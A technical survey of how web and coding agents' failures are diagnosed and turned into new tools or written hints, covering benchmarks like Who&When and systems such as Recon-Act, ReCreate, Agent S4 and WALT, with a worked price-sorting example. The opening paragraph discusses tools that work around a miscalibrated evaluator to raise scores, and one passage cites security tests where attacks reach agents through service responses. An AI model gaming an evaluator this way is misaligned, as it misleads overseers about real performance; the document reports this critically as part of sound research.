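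Writing code to compensate for a broken site or a wrong evaluator can do harm. For example, if an evaluator rejects correct answers because of their format, a tool that reformats every answer would raise the score without helping users. *CARE* (2026), which concerns customer-service agents in production, warns against teaching a model to work around a broken tool or a miscalibrated judge. When its analysis can't isolate one cause, it labels the cause "unknown" or records several. That seems wise, because an Analyst required to always name a cause will sometimes invent one.

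Randomness makes it harder to sort failures by cause. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out that after a single failure, developers may be unable to tell whether the cause was a real defect, an unlucky sample, a condition of the environment, or some mixture of these.

### How web agents fail in practice

Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, measured how often different types of failure occur on WebArena-Lite. Their analyzer, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigns each failed run to one of four types by applying fixed rules in order:

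- The agent stopped at the wrong page or gave a wrong answer.
- It got stuck midway, repeating an action or a short cycle of actions.
- It made no reasonable attempt, for example by quitting almost at once, or it reached the right page and didn't finish.
- Anything else, including system errors.

In the breakdown, getting stuck midway was the most common type of failure for all three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's smaller open model Gemma, and a version of Gemma fine-tuned on demonstrations), accounting for roughly 42% to 49% of failures. The original Gemma made no reasonable attempt in about 32% of its failures. These models are well behind those of late 2026, but Gan and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT 5.5, where fruitless scrolling was a leading cause of failure.

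Wang and colleagues compared the analyzer's labels with human labels for 40 failed runs, ten of each failure type, and 37 matched. This check covered only the type of failure. The analyzer also looks for the step where the agent went wrong, by comparing the failed run with successful runs from stronger agents or from the training data and finding the first significant divergence. In one task, the agent had to identify a college in Pennsylvania where *The Chair* was filmed and then find it on a map. At step 3, the agent opened the page for a 2007 film of the same name, and its later steps followed from that mistake. If a run ends in a loop, the analyzer marks the step where the agent entered it.

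Percentages of this kind depend on which tasks a benchmark contains. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports a set of security tests in which 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent through a service's response, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the attack that way to begin with. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference between the routes. Similarly, if a benchmark is full of long forms, many agents will get stuck in forms.

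### A fault in the harness or a limit of the model

A stuck agent might need a better tool or might not understand the task. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, describe a test for distinguishing these causes across several attempts at a task.

They attribute a failure to the harness, the machinery around the model, if it made the run fail even though the model's written reasoning identified the right fix or the agent solved the task on at least one retry. Their examples come mostly from coding. An editing tool rejects the format of a correct change, a command loses track of its working folder, the harness drops an earlier requirement when it shortens the history, or the control loop ends before the agent has run its tests. The equivalent on a shopping site would be a model that writes "the cheapest red blanket is item 12" and then clicks, but nothing changes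 on the screen.

The test gives the opposite result if the tools work, the model receives its observations intact, and every retry still fails because of faulty reasoning. The system then proposes no change to the harness, since more searching would waste computing power on a gap in the model's knowledge.

This is a good default, but it could miss Recon-Act's grid view. In that case, the clicks worked and the screenshot arrived, but the agent chose the wrong picture. An automated analyzer might well conclude that the model was bad at recognising pictures and leave the harness alone, even though the harness could be changed to enlarge them. The diagnosis depends on what counts as an "intact" observation, because a picture can reach the model undamaged and still be too small to read. Before giving up on a task, an Analyst should therefore check whether the model would succeed with the same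 information in another form.

The condition about retries is also generous. If an agent succeeds once in ten attempts, the other nine may have failed because of unrelated mistakes, with no single fault in the harness to repair.

*CARE* is more experimental. Where feasible, it replays a failed case while varying the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time, but more than one change may work. For example, a model with sharper vision might have picked the right thumbnail in list view, while the existing model might have picked it if it had a tool for switching to grid view. "The model was too weak" and "the harness lacked a tool" would then both be true, but only the second explanation is useful if the base model has to stay fixed.

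### Why one failure is rarely enough

One failed run can contain both a lasting fault in the harness and a slip that may never happen again, such as a mistyped search or a timeout. Shah and Kathrotia warn that a system that reflects on a single failure and adds a rule to the prompt can't tell the two apart. Over time, the prompt fills with narrow and sometimes contradictory rules.

Grouping failures helps because an independent slip rarely recurs across many runs. If a slip occurs in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing it in five or more of 20 runs is about 0.3%. A fault that affects half the runs would appear in about ten of the 20. One common method is to group failed runs by the error their evaluator reported and look for shared causes. AgentFixer also combines many failures to find recurring patterns.

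Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, make this more systematic. Their system, RuHarness, writes a short report on each failed run, looks for patterns that recur across tasks, and turns them into criteria such as "the agent checks the result before stopping". A model then judges whether each run met each criterion, without being told whether the run succeeded. This matters because a judge that has been told a run failed can easily find fault with any step.

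RuHarness also gives less weight to criteria with little evidence. It ranks each criterion by a cautious estimate of its usefulness, the 20th percentile of the plausible values, instead of the average. As a simplified example, suppose one pattern appears in 2 of 2 failures and another in 40 of 50. The raw rates are 100% and 80%. If all rates are assumed equally likely beforehand, the 20th percentiles are about 58% and 74%, so the pattern with more evidence ranks higher.

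Grouping failures can't separate a harness fault from a model limit, because a model's weaknesses recur as reliably as a broken tool's errors. It also can't explain why a particular run failed. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) examined 2,500 coding-agent runs and found that repeated searching was the most stable sign of difficulty. They say explicitly that such patterns are clues about where to look, not the root cause of a given failure.

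Recon-Act has few failures to group, since it starts from fewer than ten training tasks per site. Its human Analyst has to rely on knowing which problems are likely to recur. Running each task several times would take little compute and would filter out some of the one-off mistakes.

### How well models find the decisive step

The first widely used test was Who&When, a dataset Zhang and colleagues published in May 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems working on real-world questions. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. This took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels before discussing them.

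Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of prompting a language model to find the error. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. At best, the models identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. Some of the methods did worse than random guessing.

According to *DCFA* (2026), TRAIL, another benchmark from 2025, covers all the errors in a run, while work on decisive errors looks for the one whose correction could reverse the failure. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes TRAIL's two measures as predicting a failure's category and locating it in the log. A system could do well on both without identifying which error mattered most.

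By late 2026 the scores were much higher. The table gives the share of runs in which a method found exactly the right step:

| Method | How it works | Dataset | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeFA | Prompted | Who&When, 184 runs | 52.7% |
| DeFA | Prompted | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 80.3% |
| AgentScope | Prompted, with fixed checks | AgentErrata, 303 runs | 35.0% |
| RecordRoute | Trained on labelled steps | Who&When Pro, 6,257 text runs | 90.9% |
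| RecordRoute | Trained on labelled steps | TraceElephant, 218 runs | 27.1% |
| SOAP | No step labels for training | Who&When, algorithm-generated systems | 47.6% |
| SOAP | No step labels for training | Who&When, hand-built system | 34.5% |

DeFA prompts a model to map which steps used which earlier results. It then marks suspicious steps, follows their effects through the run, and looks for the correction that would have saved the task. Its score on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2% when Deng and colleagues removed the links between errors and their consequences but kept the same candidate steps. DeFA still does poorly on long runs. It found the right step only 17.2% of the time on runs of 33 to 130 steps, and many web runs are that long.

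AgentScope, Bi and colleagues' system, checks each run for the ten types of failure in their taxonomy before it chooses one error. They tested it on AgentErrata, a dataset they made by injecting failures into successful runs. Some of those runs come from WebArena, so this dataset is closer to web agents than most. GPT-5.1 alone, given the whole log, found the right step in fewer than 4% of these runs. With AgentScope, it found the right step in about 30%, and the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 35.0%.

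In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a much simpler system on runs in which the decisive step was already labelled. It represents each step by the words and letter sequences it contains, and learns to rank the decisive step above the others in the same run. A classifier then names the type of error from that step alone. With the same predicted steps, the system got the agent, step and error type all correct in 77.5% of runs when the classifier read only the selected step, compared with 69.3% when it read the whole run.

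RecordRoute scores 90.9% on Who&When Pro but only 27.1% on TraceElephant. The runs in Who&When Pro contain injected errors, whereas TraceElephant's failures occurred naturally, and injected errors may have recognisable wording that natural ones lack. Who&When Pro's runs are also much shorter, with about 6 candidate steps each compared with 27 in TraceElephant, and it has far more training examples. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap. The lower figure is probably the better guide for someone diagnosing a web agent.

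*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents the remaining method, SOAP, which learns from runs known to have failed and doesn't need anyone to mark the step where each run went wrong. SOAP runs each step through an open language model and looks for steps whose internal representation differs from the usual pattern. However, the most unusual step is often a late one. In one run, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spent the following steps trying to recover. Those attempts can look more suspicious than the click.

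SOAP therefore passes some of the suspicion backwards:

$$\text{new score}_i = \text{old score}_i + \gamma\, L_i$$

$L_i$ is a weighted average of the old scores of all the steps after step $i$. A later step gets more weight if it seems to draw more on step $i$, judging by the reading model's attention. The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the later steps count. On the algorithm-generated part of Who&When, this raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%. On another dataset it made almost no difference (61.4% to 61.8%). SOAP also uses some labels, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues chose its settings using a labelled fifth of each dataset.

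Some of the remaining error comes from disagreement about which step counts as the cause. Bi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 often picked a later step in the same chain of events as the labelled one, such as the point where the agent submitted the wrong answer. Accepting answers near the labelled step allows for this, but it can overstate a method's accuracy. With GPT-4o, AgentScope's score on the algorithm-generated runs rises from 31.8% to 77.8% if answers within three steps of the label count as correct. Those runs have at most ten turns, so the resulting seven-step window covers most of the run.

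### Can a wrong explanation lead to a useful tool?

A tool based on a wrong diagnosis can sometimes still work, because its effect depends on what it does to the page. Suppose an agent fails to sort a list by price, and the Analyst attributes the failure to a misread menu label when the menu actually closed too soon. A function that loads the sorted page directly will avoid both problems.

A wrong explanation is more harmful when it determines where the agent uses the tool. In Recon-Act, the Master uses tools' descriptions to help choose among them. If the Analyst had concluded that the agent struggled with colours, the grid view's description might have been about colours, and the Master might not have called it for other kinds of small pictures. A wrong explanation stored as general advice can also mislead the agent on later tasks.

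The best evidence that diagnosis affects later performance comes from Deng and colleagues. They took Trace2Skill, a system that turns past runs into written instructions, and replaced its analysis of failed runs with DeFA. The modified system learned from 100 spreadsheet tasks and was tested on another 100. Across two models and two kinds of starting instructions, its accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than the original system's, and 9 points higher on average. The largest gain was from 63% to 78%. The smallest gain, six tasks out of 100, could be luck, but accuracy rose in all four comparisons.

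DeFA misses the exact step in nearly half of the Who&When runs, so a diagnosis probably doesn't have to be perfect to help. But Deng and colleagues didn't report how often DeFA was right on the spreadsheet tasks, and they replaced the whole analysis of failures, not just the choice of step. Their experiment also produced instructions rather than code. A model can use its judgment when following a vague instruction, but not when a tool's output goes straight to the browser.

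### Rerunning from the suspected step

The direct way to check a diagnosis is to return to the moment before the suspected step, change one thing, and let the agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a claim about why an agent failed needs this kind of evidence, or a method validated against it. A judge who only reads the finished log can't distinguish a cause from something that happened alongside the failure.

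Several methods already do some version of this. DoVer edits a plan or message at a saved point and resumes the run. CausalFlow replaces a step, then runs the later steps where it can and otherwise predicts the result. REFLECT inserts a repair message into a recorded conversation and runs the agent again. It also tries a meaningless message and a repair at the wrong step, which are valuable controls because any interruption might make an agent reconsider and do better.

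Returning to the exact moment is difficult because it requires restoring the website (including the cart and the database), the running software, and the history that the model reads. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They restored saved copies of 24 states and compared what happened next with the original run. The restored runs always matched each other, but they differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had left out the current position of the random-number generator, and including it removed every difference.

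None of the differences changed the final verdict, and no language model took part in the test, so it doesn't show how often this problem would spoil a real diagnosis. It does show that two restored copies need to be compared with the original run as well as with each other. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no existing method that reported a comparison with the original run.

Websites add another difficulty, because an action can change the site as well as the history. If an agent put the wrong blanket in the cart at step 8, editing the history to mention the right blanket leaves the wrong one in the cart, so the rerun has to start before step 8. Researchers can reset the site and repeat the first seven actions if they host the benchmark's sites, but on a live shop they may be unable to undo an order or bring back yesterday's stock.

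Rerunning the task with the correct action supplied at the suspected step tests whether that step was decisive. Rerunning it with the proposed tool available, and letting the agent choose for itself, tests the explanation and the remedy. If most runs succeed with the correct action but not with the tool, the Analyst found the right step but was probably wrong about why the agent failed there, or the tool is badly made. If neither change helps, the search for the decisive step has to start again.

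## Writing a tool from the diagnosis

A diagnosis explains why a run failed, but a programmer also needs to know when the agent should call the new tool, what information the tool will receive, what it should return, and what should happen when it can't help. In Recon-Act, the Analyst writes a specification covering these details, and the Coder writes code to match. In ReCreate and Agent S4, two systems from 2026, a model reads the recorded runs and writes the code itself.

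### From a failed run to a specification

In this example from an invented shop, a user asks an agent to put the cheapest desk lamp in the cart. The agent opens the lamp category, which lists 40 products over four pages, with bestsellers first. It compares the ten prices on the first page and adds a $14 lamp, missing a $9 lamp on page 3. In a successful run of the same task, the agent chooses "Price: low to high" from a menu and adds the first lamp on the new list. Choosing that option changes the page's address from `/category/lamps` to `/category/lamps?sort=price&dir=asc`.

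The run failed when the agent chose a lamp after seeing only a quarter of them. The root cause is that the agent has no quick way to sort a whole category by price. A note telling it to sort before comparing prices might be enough. Code could also open the sort menu and click the right option, read all four pages and report the lowest price, or load the address of the sorted page. Loading the address needs the least code, and the two recorded addresses show how to build it.

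| Question | Specification |
|---|---|
| When should the agent call it? | The user wants the cheapest item, and the browser shows a product list in this shop |
| What does it receive? | The address of the current page |
| What does it do? | Keeps any filters in the address, sets the order to lowest price first, and goes back to page 1 |
| What does it return? | One browser action that loads the new address |
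| What if it can't help? | It returns an empty string, and the Execution Agent chooses the action |

The first row becomes the description that the Master reads when it picks a tool. The other rows are for the Coder. The last row is easy to leave out, but without it the tool might return an address even when the list is already sorted, and the browser would then reload the same page every time the Master calls the tool.

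### One interface for every tool

Every tool in Recon-Act takes the same arguments and returns a string, even though different tools need different inputs. A price sorter needs an address, an image finder needs a picture, and a tool that looks up a post's date needs the text of the page. If each tool had its own parameters, the Coder would have to design them, and another part of the harness would have to supply the right values. Recon-Act also sets the basic structure of the code in advance, so GPT-5-Chat only has to fill in the part that differs between tools.

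This means the harness can pass the same bundle to every tool, and a new tool can be used without changes to the code that calls it. A string can also hold either a fact, such as a post's date, or a browser action.

The drawback is that the harness can't determine from the result's type whether it contains an action, a fact or an error message. A tool that depends on a detail of the request, such as a price limit, may also have to extract that detail from the user's wording. *WebXSkill* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each tool its own typed parameters, which the agent fills in, as in `search_product(query="laptop")`. This makes the call more precise but gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

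### The price sorter in code

Here is a tool for the invented shop, written to Recon-Act's kind of interface:

```python
from urllib.parse import urlsplit, urlunsplit, parse_qsl, urlencode

def cheapest_first(url="", **others):
    """Show the current product list with the cheapest items first."""
    parts = urlsplit(url)
    if not parts.path.startswith("/category/"):
        return ""                          # not a product list
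    query = dict(parse_qsl(parts.query))
    if query.get("sort") == "price" and query.get("dir") == "asc":
        return ""                          # already sorted
    query.update(sort="price", dir="asc")
    query.pop("page", None)                # go back to page 1
    new_url = urlunsplit(parts._replace(query=urlencode(query)))
    return f"goto [{new_url}]"
```

The tool uses only `url`, and `**others` collects the rest of the shared arguments so that they don't cause an error. The tool splits the address into its parts, checks that the page is a product list, changes the sort order and puts the address back together. If the agent is on `/category/lamps?colour=black&page=3`, the tool returns `goto [/category/lamps?colour=black&sort=price&dir=asc]`. It keeps the colour filter but drops the page number, because page 3 of the sorted list would not show the cheapest lamps.

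This code is most dangerous when it fails silently. If the shop renames `sort` to `order`, its site may ignore the old name and show the bestsellers again. The browser reports no error, and the next call returns an empty string because the address looks sorted. The agent may then take the first lamp on the page, which could be a worse choice than the $14 one. A more careful version would read the prices on the loaded page and check that they are in ascending order.

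The function also has a bug that a quick trial might not reveal. Some shops repeat a name when the user picks two filters, as in `colour=black&colour=white`. A Python dictionary keeps only one value per name, so the function would drop the black lamps, which could include the cheapest one.

Other problems come from the shop. Its sort order may ignore discounts or delivery charges, it may put advertisements first, and the cheapest product under "lamps" may be a light bulb, so the model still has to check what it is buying. Search results may also have a different kind of address, and then the tool returns an empty string, which doesn't help the agent.

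He et al. report that the Coder often wrote price sorters with a branch only for the cheapest item. If a later user wants the most expensive lamp, someone has to extend the tool or merge it with a second one.

### Why load an address instead of clicking?

As with the red blanket, loading an address replaces several clicks, any of which could go wrong. He and colleagues wanted their price sorters and image search to work this way where possible. The harness can also read the new address to check that the browser reached the right page.

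This only works if the site stores the relevant state in the address. Sort orders, filters and page numbers are often there, but the contents of a half-completed form usually aren't. Loading an address is also fairly safe, since on a well-built site it doesn't buy or delete anything, but a tool that submits an order needs more caution.

### Hint tools and Decision tools

A Hint tool returns a string of information for the Execution Agent, while a Decision tool returns the next action as a string. The price sorter depends only on the address, so it behaves consistently enough for Decision mode. A post's date is better as a hint because the right action depends on the request. The agent might need to report the date, compare it with another or keep looking for an older post.

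The harm a mistake could do also matters. If the price sorter runs at the wrong moment, the agent loses a step or two, but a voting tool that runs on the wrong post changes the site. Recon-Act's two voting tools are nevertheless Decision tools. Clicking an upvote arrow is predictable, but choosing the right post depends on the Master having called the tool on the right page. On many forums a second click also cancels the first vote, so an extra call could undo a correct action.

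The description of the price sorter for the classifieds site has an odd instruction to call it "after every action", perhaps because a new search or filter kept resetting the order. Because the sorter is a Decision tool, it must sometimes return nothing, or the agent would only ever sort. The lamp example avoids the same problem by checking whether the list is already sorted.

### What Recon-Act's eleven tools do

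Nine of the eleven tools that He and colleagues list are Decision tools and two are Hint tools.

| What the tools do | Names | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sort a list by price | ClassifiedsPriceSorter, ShoppingPriceSorter | Decision |
| Go to a shop category, a forum or an author's posts | CategoryGuide, SubRedditNavigator, AuthorFinder | Decision |
| Find the product or post that matches a picture | ShoppingImageFinder, ImageSearcher | Decision |
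| Vote on a post | UpVoter, DownVoter | Decision |
| Report a post's date or describe its picture | PostTimeFinder, RedditImageDescriptor | Hint |

He and colleagues don't describe the failed run behind each tool, but the tool descriptions give some clues. Seven tools take the agent to the right page or put a list in a useful order, which suggests that it had trouble finding things. Chung and colleagues saw the same weakness in their agents, whose most common wrong branch was opening the wrong item.

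The voting tools replace what is normally a single click. A forum page can have dozens of identical arrows, so the agent may have pressed the wrong one. The two Hint tools return information already on the page, in the text or in a picture. The agent had probably overlooked the date in the text or misread the picture.

None of the tools fills in a form, writes a post or checks that the agent has finished. Web agents often need to do these things, and Gan and colleagues found several failures caused by unfinished forms and edits. These gaps are not surprising, since each site had fewer than ten training tasks.

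The tools are also unevenly divided among the sites, with seven for the forum, three for the shop and one for the classifieds site. The number of tools written for a site is a poor guide to how well the agent does on it. Recon-Act did worst on the forum, where it completed 27.1% of tasks and an earlier system had completed 28.7%. The shop was the only site where it beat the previous best score, by 39.3% to 32.3%.

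### ReCreate: one model diagnoses and repairs

A model that can write code can check its explanation of a failure by trying a fix. In *Trace2Skill* (2026), the model analysing failed runs is prompted to implement a minimal fix and confirm that the agent's output then matches the known solution. The lasting change is to written instructions, but the same check could be used before writing a new tool. It requires a known solution, and a fix that reproduces one answer may not help with the next task.

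*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a strong model to revise almost everything around a weaker one. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini attempts the tasks, and then the optimiser, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, edits GPT-5-mini's role description, working procedure, tools and memory. The optimiser receives the trajectory, the submitted result, the evaluator's report and access to the agent's environment. The full record is too long to read at once, so the optimiser starts from the verdict and uses an index of errors, failing tests and file operations to find the relevant steps.

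The optimiser's prompt asks whether the root cause is a gap in knowledge, in strategy or in tools. It also asks which repeated operation code could take over, and it marks creating a tool as the preferred remedy. Hao and colleagues give an example of each kind of gap:

- Data-science agents tested their statistical models on the same data they had used to fit them. The remedy was a rule to hold some data back.
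- Coding agents committed their changes before submitting, which left the evaluator with an empty patch. The remedy was a check before submission, which raised the pass rate by over 2% on its own.
- Agents spent several turns checking that a file wasn't empty, had valid syntax and could run. The remedy was a tool that does all three.

The question doesn't cover random slips or wrong evaluators, so the optimiser might try to repair an agent that had only been unlucky. ReCreate partly protects against this by working on tasks in batches of four. The optimiser proposes a change for each task, then a second pass merges the proposals and drops whatever seems specific to one task. Without this pass, the score on software engineering tasks fell from 60.2% to 57.1%.

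Each tool is a folder with a short description, full instructions and one or more scripts. The agent sees the descriptions from the start but opens the rest of a folder only when it needs that tool, so a large toolset doesn't fill its prompt. One tool from a run on Django, a Python framework for building websites, replaces a whole function when the agent supplies the function's name. The optimiser also saved a note advising the agent not to use complicated search patterns for such edits, probably because the agent had been getting them wrong.

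Hao and colleagues tested ReCreate on thirteen sets of tasks in software engineering, data science, mathematics and the simulated apps of AppWorld. None of the tasks takes place in a browser. ReCreate learned from roughly 20 to 30 tasks per domain and averaged 66.2% on the test sets. The best competing method, ExpeL, stores lessons from past runs and averaged 60.6%. The best human-designed agent scored 60.1%.

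AppWorld is probably the closest of these to a web agent's work. ReCreate solved 53.0% of AppWorld's 168 normal tasks, two more tasks than the next-best method, and 40.3% of the 417 harder ones, compared with 36.9% for the next best.

These scores combine the effects of new prompts, procedures, memories and tools, and no ablation removes only the tools. On Django the optimiser mostly wrote memories, although it was instructed to prefer tools. One memory was an instruction to run the tests named in a file of expected tests before submitting, but the agent's main instructions prohibited it from ever looking at test files. A programmer would want to resolve that contradiction before deciding which lesson had helped.

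ReCreate cost 36% to 82% less to run than ADAS, an earlier system that designs agents by repeatedly scoring complete candidates. The saving depends on having a good optimiser. When Hao and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the optimiser, the resulting agents did not beat the human-designed ones in most domains. That may help explain why Recon-Act still had a person as its Analyst in 2025.

### Agent S4 and its browser helpers

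*Evolving Agent Interfaces* (Agashe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent S4, presented in October 2026. Its toolset is a repository of functions with notes on when to use them. The task agent uses Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, and can run Python during a task. It lists the available functions, reads their documentation and calls them from its own code. A second copy of the same model, the builder, improves the repository between rounds.

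The builder learns from 30 ungraded synthetic tasks. It looks for repeated work, missing capabilities and procedures that often go wrong, because it can't compare known failures with known successes. It is prompted to write tools that work across many tasks and to treat a helper for only one task as a sign of having "stopped one level too early". Its tools should also be clearly documented, since agents tend to ignore undocumented functions.

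Agashe and colleagues started with a repository of 15 basic functions. In each of 30 rounds, the builder revised one earlier version or combined two. The task agent then used the new version to attempt the synthetic tasks and 15 validation tasks from the real benchmark. The builder never saw the validation tasks or their scores, but the scores determined which versions it worked from next and which version was selected at the end.

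The seed could list browser tabs, identify the active one and open an address. The builder added functions that return a page's text, run JavaScript in the page and send requests from inside a tab where the user is already logged in. An agent handling an expense claim used these functions to fetch the mailbox and the bank records as text. An agent with only screenshots and a mouse opened the receipts one at a time and scrolled through the card account eight times. Agashe and colleagues picked this case to illustrate the functions, so it is weaker evidence than the overall results.

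The main test was OSWorld V2, a set of 108 long tasks in desktop and web applications. All four rows use the same base model:

| What the agent could use | Tasks fully solved | Average partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | 6 | 20.7% | $1.39 |
| Python, no repository | 17 | 44.9% | $1.36 |
| Python and the seed repository | 21 | 44.9% | $1.11 |
| Python and the evolved repository | 23 | 46.9% | $1.10 |

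The abstract emphasises the 3.8-fold rise from the first row to the last. Most of that rise came from letting the agent run code directly, and the seed functions added a little more. The tools the system built for itself account for the rise from 21 to 23 tasks.

Even that difference could easily be due to chance. The agent solved 11 tasks with both repositories, 12 with only the evolved one, and 10 with only the other (p ≈ 0.83 by a sign test). The 108 tasks also include the 15 that Agashe and colleagues used to choose the winning version. On the 11 tasks solved with both, the agent averaged 103 calls with the evolved repository and 88 with the other.

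A separate experiment on ScienceBoard, which tests agents on scientific software, had a slightly better result. The repository grew from 15 functions to 64, and the number of solved tasks rose from 93 to 99 out of 169. The gain was largest for KAlgebra, a calculator and plotting program, where the success rate rose from 48% to 68%. Code seems to help most with programs that are awkward to operate by clicking.

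The evolved agent scored 21.3% on OSWorld V2, above the published scores of GPT-5.5 (13.0%, at $25.50 per task) and Claude Opus 4.8 (20.6%, at $72.40 per task). Those two agents worked through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, so the difference in scores reflects their access to the computer as much as the models.

The costs also exclude building the tools. Running the seed and 30 later versions on 45 tasks each takes 1,395 attempts. At $1.10 an attempt, this costs about $1,500, not counting the builder's own work. The evolved repository saves only one cent per task over the seed, so it would have to pay for itself by solving more tasks.

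### When a written hint is the better remedy

A written hint is plain advice in the agent's prompt, unlike a Hint tool, which runs code to obtain information. It takes the least work to produce of any remedy because nobody has to write or maintain code. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues prompted a model to compare successful and failed runs, then write a list of things to do and a list of mistakes to avoid.

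Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of remedy directly in WebXSkill. Each of their skills contains a short program and a written explanation of every step. In one mode the agent calls the program and the harness carries out the actions. In the other, the agent reads the steps and performs them itself. These are the success rates on 154 WebArena tasks:

| Base model | Skill run as code | Skill read as steps |
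|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 48.7% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.2% | 49.4% |

For GPT-5, the difference is a single task. The two models that did worse overall each solved eight more tasks with written steps than with code. Wang and colleagues found in the runs that the 122B model recovered poorly when a program failed partway. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of live websites, the 9B model did much better with written steps (84.9% against 71.9%), while the 35B model again did better with code (90.0% against 85.9%). Size alone doesn't predict which form suits a model, so the simplest approach is to try both.

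When the models chose the form for each skill, GPT-5 scored 66.2% and Qwen3.5-122B scored 42.2%, both lower than in either fixed mode. Both models chose code at least 96% of the time.

Written steps also apply to more websites. A program may depend on one site's buttons or addresses, but "search for the product, then filter by price" makes sense in almost any online shop. With steps learned only from WebArena's sites, GPT-5 completed 85.1% of the WebVoyager tasks, compared with 74.4% without any skills, even when it could issue several browser actions at once.

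A hint therefore works well when the right action depends on judgment, when the advice should apply to many sites, or when a site changes too often to keep code for it up to date. It works poorly for building an address correctly or comparing 40 prices, which a few lines of code can do the same way every time. A hint is also harder to check than code. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) explains that reading a skill's text isn't enough to find its faults, because the agent decides whether and how to follow each instruction. A programmer can run `cheapest_first` on a list of addresses and inspect the results, but has to run the whole agent to see the effect of a hint.

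Many remedies need both code and written guidance. *Skillware* (2026) describes skills in which written instructions determine when the agent needs an exact transformation and a script computes it. In WebXSkill, GPT-5's success rate fell from 69.5% to 60.4% when Wang and colleagues kept the programs but removed the explanations of the programs' steps. For the lamp shop, I would keep the function and add a note that the list starts with bestsellers and that the first result may be a bulb.

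## Tools learned from exploration and successful runs

Most systems that write code for web agents either explore a website in advance and write functions for what they find there, or turn successful runs into functions for later tasks. They also learn from some failures, but these are usually failures of a new tool when the system first tries it, rather than failures of a user's task.

### SkillWeaver: practise, then write the function

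*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a website but no tasks. A language model looks at the page and proposes a short, reusable skill that the toolset doesn't yet cover. The skill can be following a procedure (identifying a pill from its colour and imprint), reaching a part of the site (the customer reviews) or collecting data (every commit in a code repository).

The agent practises the proposed task, and a model judges whether it succeeded, based on the actions, the screenshots and the changes on the site. After a success, a model rewrites the run as a Python function, replacing the run's specific values with parameters. The function's documentation describes the state the site must be in and includes a log of earlier uses.

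SkillWeaver then tests the function, using a model to make up any inputs the function needs. The *SkillWeaver* (2025) project page has an example from a code-hosting site, where a function for deleting merged branches looked for "the text box" on the page. There were two, the site's search bar and a box for typing "delete" to confirm, so the browser raised an error. The agent typed into the right box directly, then changed the function to look only inside the confirmation dialog. This repair was fairly easy because the error message listed both boxes. If a function runs without an error but does the wrong thing, the judging model has to detect the mistake.

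Exploration with OpenAI's GPT-4o took 160 iterations per site, each a practice attempt or a test. The resulting tools raised GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena from 22.6% to 29.8%, and that of the smaller GPT-4o-mini from 9.2% to 14.1%.

On four live websites, the average rose from 40.2% to 56.2%, or about nine more of the 57 tasks:

| Live site | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Drug information | 65.0% | 87.0% |
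| Flights | 11.7% | 29.4% |
| Recipes | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Cars | 11.1% | 11.1% |

In four of the nine car tasks, the agent used the tools to reach the right place but failed the last steps, which required reading the page and its pictures closely. Someone analysing those failed runs would have started with these steps.

Some failures came from how the agent used the tools. When asked for a cookie recipe without nuts, it searched the recipe site for "chocolate chip, -nuts", but the site doesn't treat a minus sign as an exclusion. One more line in the function's documentation would probably fix this, but the agent hadn't discovered the problem during practice.

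### WALT: find what the site already does

Prabhu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *WALT*, objected that earlier systems either repeated what the agent could already do or relied on it to guess which functions would be useful. WALT looks for functions that the site's designers built, such as searching, sorting, commenting and editing a listing. It works in four steps:

1. An agent tours the site, opens its menus and lists possible tools, each with a starting address, the page elements involved and a goal.
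2. The agent demonstrates each function, including its various options, and WALT records several ways of locating every element.
3. A second agent turns the recording into a script with defined inputs, such as the permitted values of a menu. It uses fixed steps where it can, replaces clicks with an address where the site allows it, and leaves a step to a model only when the page is too changeable.
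4. A new browser agent calls the tool with test inputs.

Prabhu and colleagues describe the aim as making this sum small for each tool $u$:

$$\text{FailRate}(u) + \text{StepCount}(u) + \text{AgenticRatio}(u)$$

The sum adds the share of tests that fail, the number of browser steps, and the share of steps that need a model. It is better understood as a list of preferences, because the algorithm stops at the first version that passes. Taken literally, the sum would make removing one step worth as much as going from failing every test to passing them all.

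If a test fails, WALT's fix depends on the type of error. It can switch to a more stable way to locate an element, add a missing menu option to the permitted inputs, or go back to clicking if the address gave the wrong results. It then demonstrates and tests the tool again, and drops it if it runs out of attempts. Most tools passed on the first attempt, but a few, including one for commenting on a GitLab issue, needed four.

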